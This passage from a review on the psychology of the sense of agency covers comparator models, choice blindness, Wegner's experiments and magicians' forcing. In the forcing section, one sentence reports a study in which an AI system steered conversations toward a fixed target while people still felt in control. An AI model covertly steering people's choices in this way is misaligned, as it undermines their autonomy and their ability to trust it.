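Researchers call ease of selection a "prospective" source of agency because the information is available before the action. In all these experiments, though, participants gave their ratings after seeing the outcome. The ratings show that something about the selection affected a later judgement, but not that anyone felt more in control before pressing the key.

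### The comparator

Once a movement is under way, the brain can also check whether it is going as predicted. Engineers and physiologists developed the comparator model to explain how people control their limbs, and psychologists later used it to explain the feeling of agency. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, give an account that applies to the woman's reach as follows:

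1. She has a goal, which is to have her fingers on the dial. An "inverse model" in her brain works out the motor commands that should get them there.
2. The commands go to her muscles, and a copy of them (the efference copy) goes to a "forward model".
3. The forward model uses the copy to predict where her hand will be and what she will see and feel.
4. Her hand moves, and the actual feedback from her eyes, skin and muscles reaches her brain after a delay.
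5. The comparator checks the predicted feedback against the actual feedback. Any difference between them is the prediction error.

The full model contains three comparisons, which have different uses:

| What the brain compares | What the comparison is for |
|---|---|
| The goal and the estimated current position | Working out what movement is still needed |
| The goal and the predicted position | Adjusting the command before feedback arrives |
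| The predicted and actual feedback | Telling the effects of one's own movement from outside events, and improving later predictions |

On this account, the feeling of agency depends on the last comparison. If the feedback matches the prediction, the movement feels like one's own, and a large error suggests an outside cause. The brain also dampens sensations it has predicted. Blakemore and her colleagues showed this with a robot that stroked people's right palms when they moved a lever with their left hands. The stroke tickled more when it came 100, 200 or 300 ms late, because the prediction cancelled less of the sensation. None of the participants noticed the delays.

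The error can likewise correct a movement without the person feeling that anything is wrong. In one experiment that Blakemore and colleagues describe, a target moved while participants' eyes were moving. They did not see it move, but their hands changed course towards its new position. In another, participants' hands began to correct for a target's jump more than 200 ms before the participants became aware of it.

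*The case for the comparator model* (Carruthers, 2010) discusses a study by Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod in which participants drew a straight line on a screen without seeing their hands. The computer tilted the line, so they had to move their hands at an angle to keep it straight. They always succeeded, but reported a tilt only when it was at least 15 degrees. With tilts of 5 or 10 degrees, they corrected their movements without knowing it.

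These participants still felt that they were drawing the line, so the experiments show that people can correct an error they do not feel, but not that they can perform the whole action without a sense of agency. Critics of the comparator model cite the same results against it, because the participants felt in control even though they were unaware of their actual movements. Carruthers replies that the model requires the brain to use the feedback but does not require the person to be aware of it, and that participants could not have corrected their movements without using it.

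This reply saves the comparison, but if a sense of agency required an exact match, even a tilt of 5 degrees should have weakened it. The model must therefore allow for some error, and the amount seems to vary. In *Effect of Distorted Visual Feedback on the Sense of Agency*, Farrer, Bouchereau and colleagues (2008) showed people altered versions of their own movements and asked whose they were. Participants attributed the movements to someone else only when the spatial mismatch was large. *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* reports that after practice with noisy visual feedback, people failed to notice a wider range of errors, although they reached for targets as accurately as before.

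How successful a movement looks also affects the feeling of control. In *Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency during continuous body movements*, participants in virtual reality felt less in control when their feedback was delayed or they wore a one-kilogram weight on the wrist. Their sense of agency recovered somewhat when the display showed the hand halfway between its true position and the position they were aiming for, which made the feedback less accurate but the movement look more successful.

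### How the brain might combine its evidence

People may have several kinds of evidence about their control at once, including the ease of selection, the prediction error and what they already believe about the situation. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, propose that the brain combines them as it combines sight and touch when it judges the size of an object. It gives more weight to the more reliable evidence. If source i suggests the value xᵢ, and its errors have standard deviation σᵢ, the rule is:

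```
estimate = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + …

wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …)
```

The weights add up to 1, and a source with small errors gets a large weight. The formula can include prior belief as another source if it also has a normal distribution.

Suppose the woman wants to know how much the temperature depends on her dial, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). In this invented example, her past experience suggests a value of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Today she turns the dial and watches a thermometer, and its readings suggest a value of only 0.3.

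- If the readings are steady, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the belief counts for 1/0.2² = 25 and the readings for 1/0.1² = 100. The weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and her new estimate is (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.40.
- If colleagues keep opening the window and the standard deviation of the readings rises to 0.4, they count for only 1/0.4² = 6.25. The weights are now 0.8 and 0.2, and her estimate is (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.70.

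The readings suggest the same value in both cases, but she largely ignores them when they are noisy. Someone who strongly believes she is in control can therefore keep believing it for a long time in a noisy environment, even though she combines her evidence correctly.

Moore and Fletcher cite two experiments on intentional binding in support of the proposal. In one, a hint about the coming outcome affected binding more when the participant moved involuntarily and so produced no motor signals of her own. In the other, the actual outcome mattered more when it was hard to predict. They admit this evidence is indirect, because nobody had varied the reliability of two sources independently, as researchers had done for sight and touch.

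Later results fit the rule less well. The rule implies that ease of selection should matter most at the start of a block of trials, when participants do not yet know which colour follows which action, and less as they learn. In the pooled analysis by Sidarus and colleagues, the effect of ease of selection stayed constant when the instructions directed attention to timing. When the instructions directed attention to the colours, the effect grew from almost nothing on the first trial to about 0.29 log-odds on the thirty-sixth. It may have grown because conflict during selection makes it harder to learn what an action does, or because the first ratings were too low for the conflict to lower them further.

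In another experiment, each action produced its usual colours on about two-thirds of trials and other colours on the rest. Opposing primes reduced ratings of control only when the colour was unexpected. This raises a different problem for the formula. With fixed weights, it is a simple sum, so a prime should lower the estimate by the same amount whatever colour follows. Chambon and colleagues suggest that people assume they are in control until they have enough evidence against it. On this view, it takes both an opposing prime and an unexpected colour to weaken the assumption.

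### Having real alternatives

If the sense of agency includes a sense of choosing, people should feel more in control when they can choose, and their ratings mostly support this. Sidarus and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported more agency over actions they had chosen than over those they had been told to perform. In *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency*, the average rating of control was 5.07 when participants acted freely and 3.78 when they were coerced. But coercion is unpleasant and involves another person's will, so this difference may not come from the number of options alone.

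Binding is less sensitive to choice. In *The causal neural substrates underpinning prospective and retrospective sense of agency*, Pryke, Jayachandran and Martin (2025) had 104 people press either of two keys freely, or the one an arrow pointed to. A sound then signalled whether they had won or lost points. Binding averaged 77 ms for free choices and 72 ms for instructed ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Binding was larger after wins (87 ms) than after losses (62 ms). However, the sounds were random, so the choice of key did not affect the result. Pryke and her colleagues acknowledge that this was a very limited kind of freedom. An experiment in which the options led to different results could still find an effect of choice.

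Having more options and finding it easy to choose may each strengthen the feeling of control, but extra options can also make choosing harder. If both effects are real, people should feel most in control when they have several options and one clearly appeals to them. None of these experiments tested that combination.

### Changing the feeling by stimulating the brain

Brain scans can show which areas are active when people feel more or less in control, but not whether the activity contributes to the feeling. Stimulating an area is a better test of this. Chambon and his co-workers had found that activity in the angular gyrus, part of the parietal lobe towards the back of the brain, rose when a prime and a response conflicted. The more it rose, the less control participants reported. The team then applied single magnetic pulses to the left angular gyrus. A pulse during selection abolished the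 effect of the primes on ratings of control, but a pulse just after the coloured circle appeared did not.

The pulses did not change how quickly participants selected their actions, even though they stopped the conflict from affecting participants' sense of control. This suggests that the brain monitors the conflict separately from resolving it, and that selection does not depend on the monitoring. However, the pulses did not completely remove the feeling of control, and the task only required people to follow an arrow.

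Other studies have targeted the check on movement. *Brain stimulation technique alters human perception of physical control* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments led by Ondřej Bečev at the Czech National Institute of Mental Health. Participants steered a cursor around obstacles while a program occasionally bent its path. They pressed a button whenever they felt a discrepancy. An alternating current of 60 cycles per second over the right inferior parietal lobule, the region that contains the angular gyrus, made them better at detecting the interference, while magnetic pulses at 10 or 20 per second, given before the task, made them worse. Almost everyone recognised the periods without interference, so the task could not show whether stimulation improved this too.

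In *10 Hz rTMS over right parietal cortex alters sense of agency*, Ritterband-Rosenbaum, Karabanov and colleagues (2014) had earlier applied pulses to the same region in 12 adults. According to the review *The Agent Brain*, these people made the opposite mistake, feeling that something outside them was disturbing movements that they fully controlled. They received the pulses during the task rather than before it, which may explain the difference. Both results suggest that the region helps detect mismatches, but they do not establish what it compares. In *Cortical candidates for self-other distinction based on visual and action cues*, Limanowski (2026) points out that an area could detect a distorted cursor or hand by comparing what people see with what they feel in their muscles and joints. This comparison would require no copy of the motor command, and it would not show whether the person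 had caused the movement.

Studies that measure binding have given weaker results. Pryke and her co-authors also passed a weak current through either the left prefrontal cortex or the left temporoparietal junction, which lies close to the angular gyrus. Binding was 91 ms with prefrontal stimulation and 55 ms with temporoparietal stimulation. Neither figure differed significantly from sham stimulation at the same site, and prefrontal stimulation did not specifically strengthen binding for free choices. In the temporoparietal group, 39 of 52 participants correctly guessed which session used real stimulation, so their expectations may have contributed to the results. In *Neurostimulation and Sense of Agency*, Bonuomo, Perrotta and colleagues (2025) stimulated the cerebellum, which many researchers think contains the forward model, and found no significant effect on binding in two experiments.

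Moore and Fletcher describe a study in which Michel Desmurget and his co-workers directly stimulated the brains of seven patients during surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex made patients feel that they intended to move, and stronger stimulation made them believe they had moved when their muscles had done nothing. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made them move without realising it. Parietal stimulation produced no movement, so the patients' belief that they had moved cannot have come from feedback that matched a prediction. Moore and Fletcher conclude that an internal signal can be enough. However, the patients could not see their bodies, and believing that one has moved is not quite the same as feeling in control.

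### What an early feeling of control could be for

People often have to wait to find out whether an action has worked. The woman may turn the dial and feel no warmer for half an hour. Chambon and colleagues suggest that in the meantime, people use how easily they selected the action to predict whether it will work. They learn from experience that when they know at once what to do, they usually get what they want. A good tennis player who selects a backhand smoothly may have a fair idea of where the ball will land before it does.

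An action can be easier to select without giving a person more control. In the priming experiments, participants had exactly as much influence over the colours after an opposing prime as after a matching one. Chambon and colleagues accept that the extra control people felt was an illusion, but think it a useful one, because ease and control usually go together outside the laboratory. Their review includes no measurements of how often this happens.

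The computer game provides some evidence. In all three experiments, students played worse when selection was harder, so difficulty accurately predicted that they would catch fewer of the right items. But it did not indicate whether the box followed the mouse. Ease of selection may therefore predict success in familiar tasks without measuring control. After years of practice, the woman could turn a dummy dial smoothly, and this ease would support her feeling of control over a temperature that she cannot change. A prediction should also have less influence as results come in, but in the pooled experiments the influence of ease of selection did not decline as participants learned what their actions did.

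An early signal might also affect what people learn. Sidarus and colleagues give the example of a novice at darts who hits the bull's-eye with her first throw. She was unsure how to throw and probably lucky, so it makes sense for her to learn less from that throw than from one she had selected with ease. But Chambon and colleagues predict that people who mistake a difficult choice for a lack of control may do less to correct their behaviour afterwards. Neither team had tested its suggestion directly.

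## How people infer afterwards that they chose, and how the inference fails

In nearly all the experiments on ease of selection and prediction, participants rated their control after seeing the outcome, so they may have worked out part of their answer at that point. The psychologist Daniel Wegner thought that people work out even the feeling of having willed an action. Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), compare this to watching one billiard ball strike another. An observer sees one movement and then another, and infers that the first ball moved the second. Similarly, people notice a thought and then an action, and infer that the thought caused the action. According to Wegner and Wheatley, they feel that they willed it when three conditions hold:

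- The thought comes shortly before the action (priority).
- The thought fits the action (consistency).
- Nothing else seems to have caused the action (exclusivity).

Wegner and Wheatley imagine someone looking at a tree on a windless day who thinks that a certain branch is about to move, and then sees it move. If this happened twice, she might begin to feel that she was moving the branch. She would not feel this if the branch moved before she thought of it, if something else moved, or if she noticed a lumberjack at work on the tree. They suggest that people come to feel that they move their own arms and legs in the same way.

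They can only guess how soon the action must follow the thought, and their guesses range from about 3 seconds, after which the mind tends to wander, to about 30 seconds, the limit of short-term memory without rehearsal. If the woman in the cold office decided in the morning to turn up the thermostat and did so absent-mindedly that afternoon, the theory predicts that she would hardly feel she had willed it.

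On this account, unconscious processes produce both the thought and the action. The thought may also help cause the action, but the feeling of will does not depend on this. The comparator model, by contrast, relies on a copy of the motor command. If people instead compare only a conscious thought with what they see happen, they could feel that they willed a movement for which their brain issued no command.

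### The "I Spy" experiment

Wegner and Wheatley tested this with 51 students. Each student shared a small board, mounted on a computer mouse, with someone who seemed to be another student but worked for the experimenters. Together they moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 toys. Every 30 seconds or so, the student heard music, the signal to stop the cursor. She then marked a point on a line that ran from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the experimenters converted her mark to a score from 0 to 100.

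The student also heard words through headphones, supposedly as a distraction. The accomplice heard instructions instead, which on four trials were to stop the cursor on a particular toy, such as a swan. The student heard the word "swan" 30, 5 or 1 seconds before the stop, or 1 second after it. On all other trials, the accomplice let the student make the stop.

Students gave the forced stops an average score of 52. Scores were higher when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came much earlier or just afterwards. Students gave their free stops an average of 56, about the same as they gave forced stops that followed a well-timed word. Hearing a toy's name did not reliably draw the cursor towards it on free trials, so the students probably had not helped to make the forced stops.

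The evidence is thin. The accomplice often could not force the stop, which left only 27 to 40 usable ratings at each interval, and only eight students had usable ratings at all four intervals. The effect of timing was statistically significant, but not by much (p is about 0.03). Students also gave a score of 56 to stops they really had made, which suggests that sharing the board left them unsure of their own part even in these.

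Another difficulty is the wording of the scale, on which students rated how far they had intended each stop, not how far they had caused it. Many said afterwards that they had searched the picture for the toys they heard named. If a student had found the swan and was about to stop there when the accomplice stopped the board, she could truthfully say that she had intended the stop, and she would be mistaken only about who made it.

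### The "helping hands" study

In Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman's *Vicarious Agency* (2004), participants faced a mirror with their arms hidden under a smock. A helper stood behind them, out of sight, and reached forward through the sleeves, so that the helper's arms appeared where the participants' arms should have been. The helper followed recorded instructions, such as to wave with the right hand. It was obvious who was moving. Participants then rated how much control they had felt over the arms and how far they had consciously willed them to move, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The third experiment added a similar question, and the table gives the average ratings.

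| Experiment | What participants heard | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| First (33 people) | The helper's instructions | 3.00 |
| | Nothing | 2.05 |
| Second (137 people) | The helper's instructions | 2.46 |
| | Instructions for other movements | 1.77 |
| | Nothing | 1.74 |
| Third (123 people) | The instructions 3 seconds early | 2.55 |
| | The instructions at the same time as the helper | 2.02 |
| | The same, while slightly copying the movements | 2.87 |
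| | The same, while tapping their legs | 2.32 |
| | The instructions 3 seconds late | 1.71 |
| | Nothing | 1.82 |

Hearing the right instruction in time raised the ratings, while hearing it late or hearing the wrong one did not, as priority and consistency predict. But every average was well below 4, the middle of the scale, so most participants felt little control over the arms. In the third experiment, participants who simply heard the instructions along with the helper gave ratings only 0.2 points higher than those who heard nothing. The difference was clear when Wegner and colleagues pooled all four groups that heard the instructions in time. The highest ratings came from people who were also moving their own hands, which suggests that signals from the body also contribute.

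Participants might have given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted, so the second experiment included a physical measure. The helper snapped a rubber band against his or her own wrist before and after the series of movements, while electrodes recorded how much the participant sweated. All three groups reacted to the first snap, but only those who had heard the right instructions reacted as strongly to the second. This reaction is hard to attribute to a wish to please the experimenters, but it was unrelated to how much control people reported. It may therefore show only that they were more involved with the arms, not that they felt in control of them.

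People can also fail to credit themselves with actions they did perform. In experiments that Wegner and Wheatley describe, students answered easy yes-or-no questions on behalf of another person, whose fingers rested on theirs, by trying to sense that person's unconscious finger movements. The other person had not heard the questions. The students answered 87% of them correctly, but gave the other person 37% of the credit for the answers. This supports the third condition, since the students had another possible cause for their own key presses, namely the other person.

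### Choice blindness

People can also be mistaken about which option they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After three of the choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

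Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting those they said afterwards they had noticed. They noticed more when they had unlimited time to choose, but using less similar faces made no difference. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

The participants explained these "choices" with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fit only the face they had picked, such as saying that the woman was smiling while they looked at a solemn face. So people sometimes kept a trace of their real reason even when they did not object to the swap.

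In Hall, Johansson and Strandberg's *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), 160 people in a park rated their agreement with moral statements on a nine-point scale. When they turned the page, a slip of paper came off the form and exposed reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted to. The experimenter then asked them to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with stronger opinions noticed more often, but participants still missed 31% of the reversals of statements they had rated at either end of the scale.

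Researchers have also altered answers to political questionnaires, in Sweden (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*) and in Argentina (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*). Detection rates vary widely:

| What the researchers changed | Changes noticed |
|---|---|
| Chosen face | 13% at the time, at most 26% in all |
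| Answers about moral principles | 44% |
| Answers about current moral issues | 50% |
| Political answers, Sweden | at most 22% |
| Political answers, Argentina, in person | 40% |
| Political answers, Argentina, online | 45% |

The online figure counts people who asked to change the altered answer, which is only an indirect sign that they had noticed.

The Swedish experiment also shifted people's voting intentions, but the Argentine ones did not. None of the 56 people interviewed in Buenos Aires switched candidates. Online, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those with unaltered answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were less confident in the altered answers, even those they didn't correct. Rieznik and colleagues suggest that participants had detected the changes unconsciously.

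### Noticing without saying so

Perhaps some participants had consciously noticed the swaps and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran two computer versions of the task and later asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs. In the first, 41 people chose between colour photographs. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time, and later identified 83% of those they had not reported. Ten people never objected during the experiment, but later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps. Nine of the ten said they had taken the swaps to be part of the experiment, and eight admitted to giving reasons for a picture they had not chosen.

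The second experiment used black-and-white faces, like many earlier studies. Its 23 participants reported 60% of the swaps at the time but later identified only 29% of those they had not reported, and some of these may have been guesses. Grassi and colleagues take this to show how hard unfamiliar faces are to remember. So their strongest evidence that people notice swaps without reporting them comes from the pictures least like those in the original study.

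Their other evidence comes from participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. In both experiments, the pupils were wider after a swap than after an honest outcome, even when people did not report the swap. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people had noticed the swaps. With the faces, however, the pupils also widened at swaps that people neither reported nor later identified. Pupil size alone cannot show whether people noticed these swaps and then forgot them, or whether their brains registered a mismatch that never reached awareness.

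Hall and colleagues argued that silent detection was unlikely in their moral survey because participants seemed surprised when they learned about the trick. This is reasonable, since a well-performed trick gives people no reason to suspect the form. Grassi and colleagues accept that their findings may not fully carry over to such experiments, but they see no reason why silent detection should occur only on computers. The original 13% therefore probably underestimates how often people notice, though nobody knows by how much.

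Choice blindness also depends on how much people care and how well they know the options. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85% of the swaps. In their own experiments, people were more likely to object when they had been confident in their choice. Someone who found two faces equally attractive may accept the one she is given.

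In all these studies, people selected an option before the experimenter interfered. The participant who pointed at the blonde woman had already compared two faces and chosen one, so her later mistake could not have affected that choice, though it might affect her next one. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, produced the opposite error, in which people confidently rejected an outcome they wanted because they had reached it through an incorrect action. The error changed their later preferences. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 review, describes lasting changes in attitude after choice-blindness experiments, while *Depolarizing American voters* claims only that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least momentarily.

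### When a later event changes an earlier choice

In choice blindness experiments, participants point to an option before the swap, so their choice can be distinguished from their later error about it. When people choose silently, only they can report when they chose. *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice* (Bear and Bloom, 2016) showed that these reports can be wrong. Participants saw five white circles and were asked to quickly choose one in their heads before a randomly selected circle turned red. They then reported whether the red circle was the one they had chosen.

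If people really choose before a circle turns red, their choice should match the red circle one time in five. When the circle turned red soon after they thought they had chosen, they reported a match significantly more often than that. With longer delays, the rate fell to chance. The effect also appeared when people chose between only two options.

A small number of affected choices is enough to produce such a pattern. Suppose that the red circle determines a fraction q of the reported choices and that people choose the rest independently. The expected rate of matches is then:

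```
q + (1 − q)/5
```

If people made up their choice afterwards on one trial in ten (q = 0.1) and chose independently on the other nine, they would report a match 28% of the time. The value of q here is invented, but the example shows that a match rate above 20% does not mean that people usually make up their choices afterwards.

Bear and Bloom suggest that the brain may process the red circle while the person is still choosing. The circle would then influence the choice unconsciously, and the person would become aware of the circle and the choice in the wrong order. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Choice May Sometimes Be A Cognitive Illusion*, Bear says that "our minds may be rewriting history".

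A general wish to seem good at the task would produce extra matches at every delay, so it does not explain why matches fall to chance at longer delays. But people may claim the red circle only when they are unsure whether they had finished choosing, which is most likely when the circle changes quickly. Neither explanation implies that a choice completed well before the red circle appears can be revised. Bear told the magazine Inverse that many studies of choice, including this one, ask people only to pick something at random or flex a wrist. The woman choosing between a jumper and a thermostat has a reason to prefer one, and the experiment does not show that a flash of colour would change what she says she chose.

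### Magicians' forcing

In a technique called forcing, a magician steers a spectator towards a particular card or outcome while the spectator believes that the choice is her own. The trick depends on this belief, because predicting her card isn't impressive if she thinks the magician made her take it.

Toida divides the techniques according to what the performer controls:

- A selection force makes one option more likely. In the "position force", a card's place in a row makes spectators more likely to take it, perhaps partly because it is easier to reach.
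- An outcome force breaks the link between the spectator's action and the result. In the "criss-cross force", she cuts the deck wherever she likes, but the cut does not determine which card the performer reveals.
- An interpretive force changes what her response means. If two cards remain and she touches the one the performer wants, he tells her to keep it. If she touches the other, he discards it.

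Experiments have found that people report feeling free or in control when magicians use forcing techniques to influence which card they end up with. None of the techniques described here makes a spectator feel that she chose when she did nothing, but what she can get wrong depends on the technique. With a position force, she compares the cards and takes one, so she is right that she chose and wrong only if she thinks nothing guided her. With a criss-cross force, she chooses where to cut the deck but has no control over which card she gets. With an interpretive force, she touches a card, but the performer decides afterwards whether touching it counted as choosing it.

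Toida therefore argues that intentional binding could be the same whether a spectator turns over a forced card or a freely chosen one, because her hand turns the card in both cases. Toida calls the link between a choice and the person who regards it as her own "authorship binding". To study it, researchers would have to measure separately how far a technique shifts people's choices and how far people regard those choices as theirs.

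The term names a problem, but there is not yet a way to measure it. Toida offers no new data but describes a result that would count against the account. If equally strong influences always reduced people's sense of authorship by the same amount, whichever technique the performer used, researchers would not need to ask which parts of the choice a technique leaves intact. Toida also cites a 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which an AI system steered conversations towards a fixed target and people still reported fairly high agency.

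Wegner and Wheatley describe a laboratory counterpart in which magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex influenced which index finger people moved, especially when they responded quickly. The participants still thought they were choosing freely, though Wegner and Wheatley note that the study gave few details of how it assessed this. As with the position force, people's own decision processes may still have played a part in the choice despite the outside influence.

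### Do these errors make conscious choice an illusion?

Wegner drew a large conclusion from such errors, together with Libet's work on timing. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People feel that they willed an action because they infer that a thought of theirs caused it.
2. This inference can be wrong. People take credit for movements that others make and deny credit for movements of their own.
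3. So the feeling is not a direct perception of a thought causing an action.
4. So the belief that conscious thoughts cause actions rests on an illusion.

Steps 1 to 3 are plausible, though the evidence from the experiments is weaker than their fame suggests. In a summary of his book, Wegner calls conscious will "an indication that we think we have caused an action", which doesn't imply that people are usually wrong. Step 4 is the problem, and Wegner and Wheatley are inconsistent about it. They write that "believing that our conscious thoughts cause our actions is an error", but also that thoughts may have deep and important causal connections to actions. They accept that the feeling of will can indicate that the mind is causing an action, especially in people who interpret themselves well.

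The philosophers Nahmias (2005) and Alfred Mele argue that cases in which the experience of will misleads people do not show that it always does. Vision also depends on unconscious inference and produces illusions, but people can usually trust it to find a door.

How often people are right when they feel they willed a movement depends partly on how often someone else causes their movements. Suppose, with invented figures, that people feel they willed 98% of the movements they make and half of those that someone else secretly makes for them. If an experimenter makes half of all the movements, the feeling is correct in 0.49/(0.49 + 0.25), or about 66%, of cases. If other people make only one movement in a thousand, it is correct about 99.95% of the time. People are equally easy to fool in both cases, but the feeling is usually correct outside the laboratory because other people rarely move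 our hands for us there.

Wegner needed a shared board or a hidden helper to produce these effects, and no group watching the helper's arms gave an average rating above 3 out of 7. In *The mind's best trick*, Wegner writes that experiences of will "frequently depart from actual causal processes". The experiments show that such departures are possible, but not that they are frequent in ordinary life.

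These replies defend people's judgements about who performed an action, but they do not rule out Wegner's suggestion that an unconscious process produces both the thought and the action. If it does, the woman could always be right that she turned the dial and still be wrong that her conscious thought made her do it. The "I Spy" experiment cannot settle whether conscious thoughts cause people's own actions, because it concerns a movement that someone else made. A better test would be to change what people consciously intend and check whether they then act differently.

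Mele draws on the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's research on intentions that tie an action to a cue, such as "I'll go when the light turns green". Mele argues that people who form such plans are more likely to carry out their aims, which suggests that their intentions have effects. Someone could reply that the brain activity underlying the plan causes the action and that being conscious of the plan makes no difference, but mistakes about who stopped a cursor do not support that further claim.

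Wegner and Wheatley cite Gollwitzer's work too, but to make the point that once the cue arrives, the person may act automatically, without thinking about it again or feeling that she willed it. If Mele is also right, a conscious intention can help produce an action that the person does not feel she willed. The intention and the feeling would then be separate, so evidence that the feeling is unreliable would not be evidence that the intention did nothing.

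## How an estimate of control guides learning and the choice of strategy

Someone who misjudges her influence on an event may learn the wrong lesson from it. Suppose the woman in the cold office turns up the thermostat and the room gets warmer. If the dial works, she should predict the temperature from how she sets it. If it is a dummy, she will do better to ignore it and predict from the situation alone, such as the weather and the time of day.

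She would learn more slowly if she always included her own actions in her predictions. If the dial has ten settings, she must learn what happens at each one separately, using only a share of her observations. She may also mistake chance differences between the settings for real ones. An estimate of how much control she has lets her judge whether the extra detail is worth learning.

Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, explain that control depends on two probabilities, that of the outcome when one acts and that of the outcome when one does not. She therefore can't estimate her control just by counting how often the room warms up after she turns the dial. If it warms up 70% of the time whether or not she turns the dial, she has no control. Comparing the two probabilities can still mislead her if she usually turns the dial first thing in the morning,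 just as the boiler starts. Warmth will then follow turning the dial more often than leaving it alone, although the dial does nothing. She needs to know whether turning the dial helps predict warmth once she has taken the situation, including the time of day, into account.

Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022), in *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, measure this with a quantity called transfer entropy:

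```
H(next state | current state) − H(next state | current state, action)
```

H is the remaining uncertainty about the next state, in bits. If a person presses two switches equally often and each reliably produces a different result, knowing which one she pressed removes one bit of uncertainty. If both produce the same result, it removes none. The reduction in uncertainty is also zero if she always presses the same switch, because her action then adds no information, so she has to vary her behaviour to discover that she has control.

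### An actor and a spectator

Ligneul and colleagues propose that the brain approximates transfer entropy by running two predictive models in parallel. The "actor" model predicts the next state from the current state and the person's action, while the "spectator" model uses only the current state. In the Champalimaud Foundation's *A question of control* (2022), Romain Ligneul compares their task to walking around a house in which every room has two coloured doors. In a controllable house, the colour of the door determines the next room, whereas in an uncontrollable house, both doors lead to the same room, which depends only on the current one.

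On the screen, shapes stood for rooms and colours for doors. The rules had exceptions and changed without warning. After every six or seven moves, participants predicted where each of the two doors in a particular room would lead. Different answers for the two doors showed that they were treating the house as controllable, and identical answers showed that they were not. No room was better than another, so participants could not use rewards to work out whether their choices mattered.

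In the model, someone goes from room s through door a into room s′. Both learners then raise the probability of the room she entered:

```
actor:      p(s′ | s, a) ← p(s′ | s, a) + α·(1 − p(s′ | s, a))
spectator:  p(s′ | s)    ← p(s′ | s)    + α·(1 − p(s′ | s))
```

They multiply the probabilities of the other rooms by 1 − α, where α is the learning rate. A running score, Ω, tracks how much better the actor has been doing, and a second formula turns this score into a control estimate, ω, between 0 and 1:

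```
Ω ← Ω + α_Ω·(p(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s) − Ω)

ω = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(Ω − threshold)))
```

The final prediction is a mixture, with weight ω on the actor's probabilities and 1 − ω on the spectator's.

Suppose a participant leaves the kitchen four times, through the blue, yellow, blue and yellow doors. In the controllable house, the blue door leads to the bathroom and the yellow door to the bedroom. In the uncontrollable house, both lead to the bathroom. Every room starts with a probability of 1/3, Ω starts at 0, and both learning rates are 0.5, a value chosen for simplicity. The example leaves out moves from other rooms and an adjustment for what participants knew about the rules from their instructions. The table gives the probability each learner had assigned to the room the participant entered next, and Ω after the move.

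| Door | Controllable: actor | Spectator | Ω | Uncontrollable: actor | Spectator | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Yellow | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| Blue | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Yellow | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.92 | −0.21 |

In the controllable house, the spectator keeps predicting the room that came up last time and is wrong. In the uncontrollable house, it predicts better than the actor because it learns from every move, while the actor learns about each door separately. With a threshold of 0.1 and a slope β of 10, the control estimate after four moves is 0.87 in the controllable house and 0.04 in the uncontrollable one. If the uncontrollable house never changed, the actor would eventually predict as well as the spectator, and Ω would return to about 0, which is still below the threshold.

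The model with both learners fitted participants' predictions better than the actor alone in all three of the team's experiments. In the first, with 50 people, it was correct 72.1% of the time about whether they would treat the house as controllable, compared with 66.5% for the actor alone. The advantage is modest. The actor alone can learn either kind of house if the rules stay the same for long enough, so the control estimate is useful when conditions keep changing but not necessary for learning.

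Participants also chose doors more slowly when their estimated control was high, and those who slowed down more made better predictions. Ligneul and colleagues infer that people select actions more carefully when they think those actions matter. The comparator described earlier checks the result of one movement, whereas the estimate of control builds up over many actions and affects how people choose the next one. But the task measured "subjective" control by a pair of predictions about doors, and a participant could give two different answers without feeling in control.

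### Reflex-like and goal-directed responses

An estimate of control could also determine whether Pavlovian or instrumental responses take over. Pavlovian responses occur whether or not they help the animal. For example, animals tend to approach signs of reward and hold back from signs of punishment. Instrumental responses depend on what an action has achieved. In one experiment, a cup of food retreated as newborn chicks approached, so they had to walk away from it to get the food. They struggled to learn this and kept moving towards the food.

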